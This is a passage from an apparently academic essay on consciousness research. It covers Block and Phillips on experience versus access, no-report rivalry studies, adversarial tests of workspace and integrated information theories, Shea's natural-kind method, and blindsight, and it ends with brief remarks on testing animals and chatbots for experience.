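Block, in *Finessing the Bored Monkey Problem*, answered that jittery dots give people little to think about, since nobody looking at them can say "there is the face again". He also argued that the two patterns look different even if people don't notice the switch, because both the individual dots and the pattern as a whole move differently. His most interesting argument starts from the mechanism of rivalry, in which the winning cells weaken until the others take over. If the contents of experience were in prefrontal cortex, this would happen there too, and would make a rivalry switch different from a real change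 of direction. Failing to find such a difference is therefore evidence that the contents are not there.

The two sides' claims are partly compatible. Block is right that the patterns can look different, but Phillips and Morales can accept this because their argument needs only that a rivalry *switch* looks like a real change. Block himself says that it does.

The argument about weakening is better, but it assumes that frontal cells would take part in the competition. They might instead receive only the winning percept, after visual areas have resolved the competition. On the workspace theory, information enters the workspace all at once or not at all, so a percept could weaken considerably in visual cortex before anything changed in frontal cortex. Phillips and Morales cite a finding consistent with this. Rivalry between invisible patterns produced switches in sensory cortex but none that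 the researchers could detect in frontal regions. Even if Block is right about where the weakening should occur, Brascamp's team looked for it only with fMRI, which Block had already said might miss it.

So Phillips and Morales have the stronger argument about this experiment. Their general claim seems hasty, though, because there are other ways to control what people think about. An experimenter could give participants a hard task that leaves them no time to think about the gratings. But the task would also take their attention away from the gratings, and a cognitive theorist could then say that they no longer experienced them. Phillips's recipe supplies the same kind of reply for the memory experiments.

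The two sides also disagree about what counts as thinking about a percept. Block wants to remove only the cognition that comes after perception, so as not to rule out cognitive theories from the start. But on the workspace theory, frontal activity that follows the percept may be the broadcast that makes it conscious, in which case removing that activity would remove the experience. Kirkeby-Hinrup, Stephens and colleagues (2025) call this difficulty "conceptual bleed" in *Methodological issues in consciousness research*. Researchers have to translate scanner signals and eye movements into words like "perception" and "decision", and those words mean different things in rival theories.

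### Newer recordings

*Decoding internally generated transitions of conscious contents in the prefrontal cortex* (Kapoor, Dwarakanath and colleagues, 2022) contains the most impressive no-report result so far. The researchers implanted electrode arrays in the lower part of the prefrontal cortex of two macaques and recorded 987 units, which were single neurons or small groups of neurons. They showed upward motion to one eye and downward motion to the other, and used the monkeys' eye movements to infer which direction the monkeys were seeing. The monkeys had never been trained to report what they saw.

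Among units that preferred one direction, 76% fired more on average when the monkey saw that direction during rivalry, and the difference was statistically significant for 40%. A computer program trained to read the direction from real changes on the display could also read it during rivalry, with up to 95% accuracy. In a control experiment, the monkeys kept their eyes still while watching a single moving pattern. The activity of their prefrontal cells still varied with the pattern's direction, so the cells were not just controlling eye movements.

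Kapoor and colleagues compared upward with downward percepts and did not subtract replay, so nothing cancelled out, and Phillips's objection to Frässle's study does not apply to theirs. Their study also shows that fMRI can miss frontal signals that electrodes detect. But it doesn't avoid the bored monkey problem. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the animals had learned no response to either direction, so they had no action to hold back. That addresses hidden decisions about how to respond, but a monkey can notice that the stripes have changed direction without planning to respond. Block adds that, with sensitive enough equipment, one might be able to decode anything from anywhere in the brain, so he thinks the important question is which areas carry the content best.

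Human studies suggest something similar. Vishne and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct ventral stream and prefrontal cortex representational dynamics*, could tell from prefrontal activity which category of picture people were looking at, and even which individual picture, on trials that called for no response. However, the participants were checking whether each picture was a target, so the study did not test perception without thought. Canales-Johnson, Beerendonk and colleagues (2023), in *Feedback information transfer in the human brain reflects bistable perception*, found that feedback signals in the brain reflect alternating perception even when people don't report it. Both sides can accept this finding, since sensory theorists such as Lamme also give feedback a central role.

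According to Mudrik and colleagues, most no-report studies still link prefrontal areas, including the inferior frontal cortex, to conscious vision after researchers exclude task-related activity. The inferior frontal gyrus also stayed active in Frässle's study, and Kapoor's electrodes were in a similar part of the macaque brain. The agreement between such different methods is probably not an accident. Mudrik and colleagues infer that cognitive theorists should give up the claim that consciousness needs widespread activity but can keep the claim that it needs prefrontal cortex. These findings don't establish the second claim, because the region might be contributing to the experience or might be where people and monkeys register what they are experiencing.

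*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest recent experiment, which tested the two theories with help from their supporters. Both sides agreed in advance on what would count as a failure. The researchers studied 256 people using fMRI, magnetic recordings from outside the head, and electrodes inside the brain. According to integrated information theory, which is a sensory theory, consciousness depends on how far a network's activity forms a unified whole. Its supporters locate that network mainly at the back of the cortex.

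Participants looked out for rare targets, such as a particular face, among pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes. When the targets were letters or letter-like shapes, the faces and objects were irrelevant to the task. The researchers trained a program on brain responses to these irrelevant pictures and tested it on responses to relevant ones. It distinguished faces from objects with over 95% accuracy using electrodes at the back of the brain, and about 70% using prefrontal ones, where the information lasted only 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. The program could reliably detect which way a face was turned from activity at the back of the brain, but hardly at all from prefrontal activity.

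An important prediction of each theory also failed. The workspace theorists had expected a second burst of prefrontal activity when a picture disappeared, but there usually wasn't one. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, insensitive equipment can't explain this, because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when pictures appeared, and other areas responded when pictures disappeared. Integrated information theory had predicted lasting synchrony among areas at the back of the brain, which the researchers didn't find.

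These results count against particular claims about where and when the relevant brain activity occurs, but they barely affect the access hypothesis. The pictures were effectively large, clear and in the middle of view, so participants had access to all of them. The missing information about direction is the most awkward result for the workspace theory, because people surely saw which way the faces were turned. But they surely could have said which way, too. If prefrontal cortex didn't carry that information, then people can both see the direction and have access to it without prefrontal cortex carrying it. Making a face irrelevant to the task also didn't stop anyone from thinking "a face", so the 70% result has the same two readings as Kapoor's.

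Block thinks studies that interfere with the brain are better evidence than recordings. Kapoor and colleagues cite reports that frontal damage impairs conscious perception and that electrical stimulation of frontal areas can cause hallucinations. Such studies can show that an area makes a difference, which correlations cannot. But if a patient with frontal damage says she no longer sees a face, while the visual areas that respond to faces remain active, she may have lost the experience or only her access to it, as with Block's patient G.K.

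*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the same two theories in mice and non-human primates. Researchers can record from and intervene in animals' brains more directly than they usually can in people's, but the animals can't report what they experienced or what they were thinking about.

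## Natural kinds, trust in report, and tests for animals and machines

Block hoped to settle the dispute by finding the theory that best explains all the data. Shea (2012), in *Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind*, agrees with the strategy but points out that Block rested most of his case on one experiment, an early version of the Amsterdam task with rectangles. Phillips's recipe works against both that experiment and the later ones. Shea wanted a much wider range of evidence and a systematic way to interpret it.

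### Shea's procedure

Shea proposes to study experience as a natural kind, a real grouping whose members share enough that we can learn about some of them by studying others. People first identified water, for example, as a clear, odourless, drinkable liquid. Samples of it behaved alike because they were all H₂O, as chemists eventually discovered. After that, people could recognise ice as water even though it isn't liquid. The surface signs were good enough to start the inquiry, and its results could then correct them.

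For experience, the procedure has four steps:

1. Collect cases in which nearly everyone agrees that a person did or did not have a certain experience. Shea accepts four signs, each of which can mislead: what people say, deliberate discriminations such as pressing one of two buttons, other voluntary actions, and later conscious memory.
2. Look for further markers, in the brain or in behaviour, that most of the positive cases share and most of the negative cases lack.
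3. Find out which markers form clusters. Markers in a cluster occur together more often than chance would predict, and finding some of them lets you predict the rest.
4. Use causal modelling to work out how many underlying kinds explain the clusters, and let the markers correct the original signs.

One possible marker of consciousness comes from experiments in which people learn to blink at a tone that is paired with a puff of air to the eye. If the puff comes during the tone, they can learn this whether or not they can report the connection. If it comes shortly after the tone stops, only people who can report the connection seem to learn. In another test, experimenters flash a word such as "frigid" and ask for a different word beginning with "fri". People who consciously saw "frigid" avoid it, while people who didn't tend to answer with it.

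Researchers trust the markers only because they accompany things like report, but Shea proves that they can, without contradiction, take a marker as evidence of an experience that someone denies having. In an invented example, people lack access to a stimulus in 1,000 cases. In 980 of them, a certain marker is also absent, and nobody has the experience. In the other 20, the marker is present, and 18 people have the experience. Lack of access correctly indicates that experience is missing in 982 of the 1,000 cases, but in only 2 of the 20 where the marker is present, so in those 20 a researcher should trust the marker. The example assumes that those 18 people had the experience, and researchers would need the clusters to discover that.

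Shea also doesn't think it fatal that we don't know in advance whether access is part of experience, because biologists have overcome similar uncertainty. Similar DNA is a good sign that two animals belong to the same species, and it might have turned out to be what *makes* them members of the same species, but biologists now think that common descent does.

### One cluster or two

If researchers found only one cluster, Shea would take it as good evidence that experience and access always occur together, because a separate kind should have some effects of its own. He illustrates this with a comedy duo in which only one partner speaks. With your eyes shut, you rely on the talker to tell you that the silent partner is there, but you could still reach out and touch him. In 2012 Shea thought a single cluster was the more likely result.

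Suppose instead that researchers found two natural kinds. One might involve local loops in the cortex, and the other long-range synchrony that makes information generally available. Local loops would normally lead to synchrony but sometimes occur without it. Shea would count this as some evidence that the local kind is experience and the long-range kind is access.

Phillips considers this the most important weakness in the proposal. Defenders of the access hypothesis already believe in preconscious information, so they can say that the local kind is preconscious processing and the long-range kind is both experience and access. The two sides would then have the same argument about better-understood brain processes.

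Shea anticipated this. He argued that our concept of experience refers to whatever makes our predictions about experience succeed, and that the local kind would underlie some of those successes. Codeine, acupuncture and deep breathing can all relieve a pain in the foot, and it would be odd if they all worked only by removing access to the pain. Phillips replies that the long-range kind would also underlie some successful predictions, so by the same reasoning our concept would refer to the long-range kind.

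Shea's case would be stronger if the local kind could produce one of the four original signs by itself. For instance, it might store a memory of something that was never generally available at the time. Then even our ordinary inferences from memory to experience would partly depend on the local kind. But a defender of the access hypothesis could reply, as with the unnoticed hiss, that the brain kept an unconscious record and the person became conscious of it later.

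So the clusters alone would not settle the question, and a researcher's existing views would influence which interpretation seemed best. In *The flawed logic of theory-free natural kind reasoning*, Davoody Beni (2026) raises a general objection of this sort to a recent version of the method, arguing that its supporters can't stay neutral between theories, as they want to, while relying on inference to the best explanation.

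### Perhaps there is no mechanism to find

Shea thought that the simplest way to find that experience occurs without access would be to discover that access has no general mechanism. Phillips answers with Dennett's comparison between access and fame. Some people really are famous, although no single mechanism makes them so. Access and experience might both be like that. If so, failing to find a mechanism of access would not refute the access hypothesis. Finding a single cluster would not support it either, because the cluster might belong to access while experience had no single mechanism.

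Bayne and Shea, in *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds*, avoid part of this problem by using a broad notion of a natural kind, on which a kind need not have one hidden essence. Members of a species resemble each other because they share ancestors, and in some other kinds the features help cause one another. Bayne and Shea accept that their method will fail if no natural kind corresponds even roughly to consciousness, but they think this is still an open question, which is a fair reason to try the method. Their approach still does not justify inferring the access hypothesis from a single cluster, because that inference assumes that experience, if it were separate from access, would have a cluster of its own.

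### Where to start

The procedure may also fail at its first step. Phillips quotes the psychologist Anthony Marcel, who held that there is "really only one criterion for phenomenal experience", the person's report. Many researchers who study perception instead count someone as aware of a stimulus if she can discriminate it better than chance, whatever she says about it. These are called subjective and objective measures, and the choice between them affects which markers researchers find. The blinking and "frigid" tests look like markers of experience to someone who trusts reports, but Phillips notes that they don't look that way to someone who trusts discrimination.

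Bayne and Shea reply that the disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because nearly everyone accepts verbal report, intentional behaviour and memory of events as signs of consciousness. Research groups that begin with different signs will each add more, and if a natural kind underlies those signs, the groups should all converge on it.

McKilliam (2025), in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, sympathises with the natural kind method but doubts that researchers with different starting points will converge if there are several kinds nearby. McKilliam compares the search with Newton's method for finding where a curve crosses zero, which starts from a guess and keeps improving it. For the curve y = x² − 4, a first guess of 1 leads to 2.5, then 2.05, and eventually towards 2, while a first guess of −1 leads towards −2, which is also a correct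 answer. Researchers who start from reports might likewise end up with global availability or self-monitoring, while those who start from discrimination end up with perceptual processing.

A mistake about the negative cases could do even more damage. If people sometimes experience things they deny seeing, Shea's procedure treats some conscious cases as unconscious. A true marker of experience would then appear in both the positive and the negative cases, and researchers might reject it for failing to distinguish them. Phillips thinks scientists have made this kind of mistake about blindsight.

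### Blindsight and the cautious observer

The best-studied patient with blindsight, known as GY, lost nearly all the primary visual cortex in his left hemisphere after a traffic accident at age eight. "I've lost all the vision to my right," he said, and as a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts. Yet in some experiments he could almost always tell which way something on that side was moving. Most researchers conclude that he perceived the movement without being aware of it. In *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), Phillips argued that patients like GY have conscious vision on the "blind" side, but that it is so poor and so unlike normal sight that they are very reluctant to call it seeing.

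Phillips relies on signal detection theory, which treats noticing a faint flash as telling a signal from random noise in the visual system. Suppose the system's response averages 0 when the screen is blank and 2 when there is a flash, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. The distance between the averages, known as *d′*, measures how sensitive the observer is. If we ask her whether she saw a flash, she also needs a criterion, a level that the response must reach before she says yes. With a criterion of 3, she will report only about 16% of the flashes and hardly ever say yes to a blank screen. If we instead show her two intervals, one of which contains a flash, and ask her which, she can pick the interval with the stronger response and will be right about 92% of the time. She would seem nearly blind on the first test and very good on the second, although her sensitivity is the same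 in both.

Her criterion is two standard deviations above the neutral point, which lies midway between the averages. The psychologists Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey estimated that GY's criterion was about the same when he answered yes or no, and about zero when he chose between intervals. His underlying sensitivity was the same on both tests with moving stimuli, but with stationary ones he seemed more sensitive when choosing between intervals. This looks like evidence that he had information he could use only unconsciously. Phillips prefers a later suggestion by Azzopardi and Cowey that GY's criterion shifted from trial to trial. An unstable criterion makes people look less sensitive than they are on yes-or-no tests, but doesn't affect a choice between intervals.

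Defenders of the usual view point out that patients can score equally well on both sides and still say they are aware only of what is on the good side. Phillips replies that equal scores don't imply equal experiences. For example, a colour-blind person can tell that a traffic light means stop by noticing which lamp is lit.

In another experiment, GY had to say where a striped pattern was *not*. When the pattern was on his blind side and had high contrast, he wrongly chose its actual location 62% of the time, almost as often as he chose it when asked where the pattern was (64%). The experimenters inferred that his information about the pattern was unconscious, since he couldn't use it to avoid that location. Phillips suggests that GY may have chosen the location with the stronger signal unless he "saw" the pattern, and only then chose the other one. With such a strict standard for seeing,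 he would rarely have switched.

People without brain damage can show a similar mismatch. In inattentional blindness, people who are busy with a task fail to notice something unexpected in plain view. Nartker, Firestone, Egeth and Phillips reported in 2025 that these people can be sensitive to features of the thing they missed, and Phillips lists the study among those in which subjects beat chance despite reporting little or no awareness. The team had presented evidence from 10,000 subjects at a conference in 2023. A cautious criterion could explain such results too, if some people saw the object faintly but not clearly enough to say they had noticed anything.

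None of this shows that a signal too weak to report is conscious. In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, Michel and Lau replied that some effects of a criterion may be perceptual. A criterion might determine what GY is willing to say, as Phillips thinks, or it might determine which signals he experiences, in which case the weaker signals could guide his choices unconsciously. The same averages, criterion and scores fit both interpretations. Michel and Lau accept that some patients keep some awareness of some stimuli. But they maintain that in other cases awareness is clearly worse than the patient's visual sensitivity, and that blindsight is important because of this gap.

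### Phillips's confidence and his humility

Phillips's confidence about blindsight is consistent with his humility about access. On his account, GY has weak experience and some access, since GY uses the visual information to make deliberate choices. Phillips therefore doesn't treat blindsight as a case of experience without access or access without experience, and he says that we can learn nothing from it about the neural or cognitive requirements for consciousness.

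Phillips's methods for blindsight and for access are harder to reconcile. His own recipe would let a critic accept the whole signal detection model and still deny that the weak signal is conscious. To resist this, he argues that his hypothesis best fits the evidence, including patients' behaviour and their descriptions of what blindsight is like. Block makes the same type of argument about access. If it can succeed for blindsight, Phillips needs to explain why it has not succeeded for access. The most natural explanation is that the evidence about blindsight is better.

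Phillips might also appeal to another of his papers, *Scepticism about unconscious perception is the default hypothesis* (2021), where he argues that we should start from a model on which all perception is conscious. But this default would not be neutral in the dispute about access. It suggests that people in Sperling's experiment experienced every letter they perceived, which is close to Block's view. A defender of the access hypothesis would have to deny that people had yet perceived the letters in the brief visual store.

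Phillips's 2026 commentary is more cautious in tone. It describes blindsight as a dispute that better methods will not end, "wherever the truth lies". The paper it discusses, *Studying unconscious processing* (Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, 2025), offers ten recommendations from researchers with varied theoretical views. One is to collect both subjective and objective measures, but researchers still won't know which to believe when the two conflict. Another is to use a graded scale and separate "brief glimpse" answers from "unaware" ones. Phillips expects this to produce some agreement about weak experiences, although people must still decide for themselves what counts as a glimpse. Running more trials can reveal slight sensitivity, and including trials with no stimulus helps to separate sensitivity from bias. Researchers would still disagree about how sensitivity and bias relate to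 consciousness.

Phillips reports that Stockart's group concedes the problem is partly theoretical. He wants more work on the field's foundations, though not more theories. He asks, for example, whether only subjective reports can measure a subjective state, or whether what people say and do about the world also expresses their point of view.

### Animals and machines

Phillips's 2018 paper does not discuss machines, and his June 2026 CV lists no paper on machine consciousness. The closest entry is a 2023 review in *Science*, written with Chaz Firestone, of George Musser's book about why physicists study consciousness and AI. Applying the puzzle to machines is therefore an inference from his work.

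Bayne and Shea observe that a test justified by a theory of consciousness is as controversial as the theory. For example, a test derived from workspace theory would pass a machine that broadcasts information to all its parts but has no local feedback loops, and fail one that has local loops but never broadcasts anything. A test derived from Lamme's theory would give the opposite results. If Phillips is right that we can't yet tell which theory is true of people, we couldn't use either test to learn which machine, if either, has experiences.

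Agreeing on workspace theory would not settle which animals and machines are conscious. McKilliam points out that the theory has no criterion for what counts as a workspace, so although information travels widely through a garden snail's nervous system, it is unclear whether the snail has one. Researchers also disagree about whether the right functional organisation would be enough to make a machine conscious.

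Reports raise different problems for animals and machines. Fish can't report anything, so we lack that evidence for them. McKilliam suggests testing fish for abilities that accompany reported awareness in people, such as quickly realising that a learned pattern no longer holds. If masking the stimulus removed those abilities in fish as it does in people, McKilliam would count that as compelling evidence of experience. Someone who follows Phillips could still ask whether the abilities depend on experience or only on access.

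A chatbot trained on human writing can produce any number of reports of experience, but it might do so only because people describe their experiences. We would then need a reason to treat its reports as evidence that it has experiences. Phillips's puzzle starts with human reports that both sides already accept as evidence.
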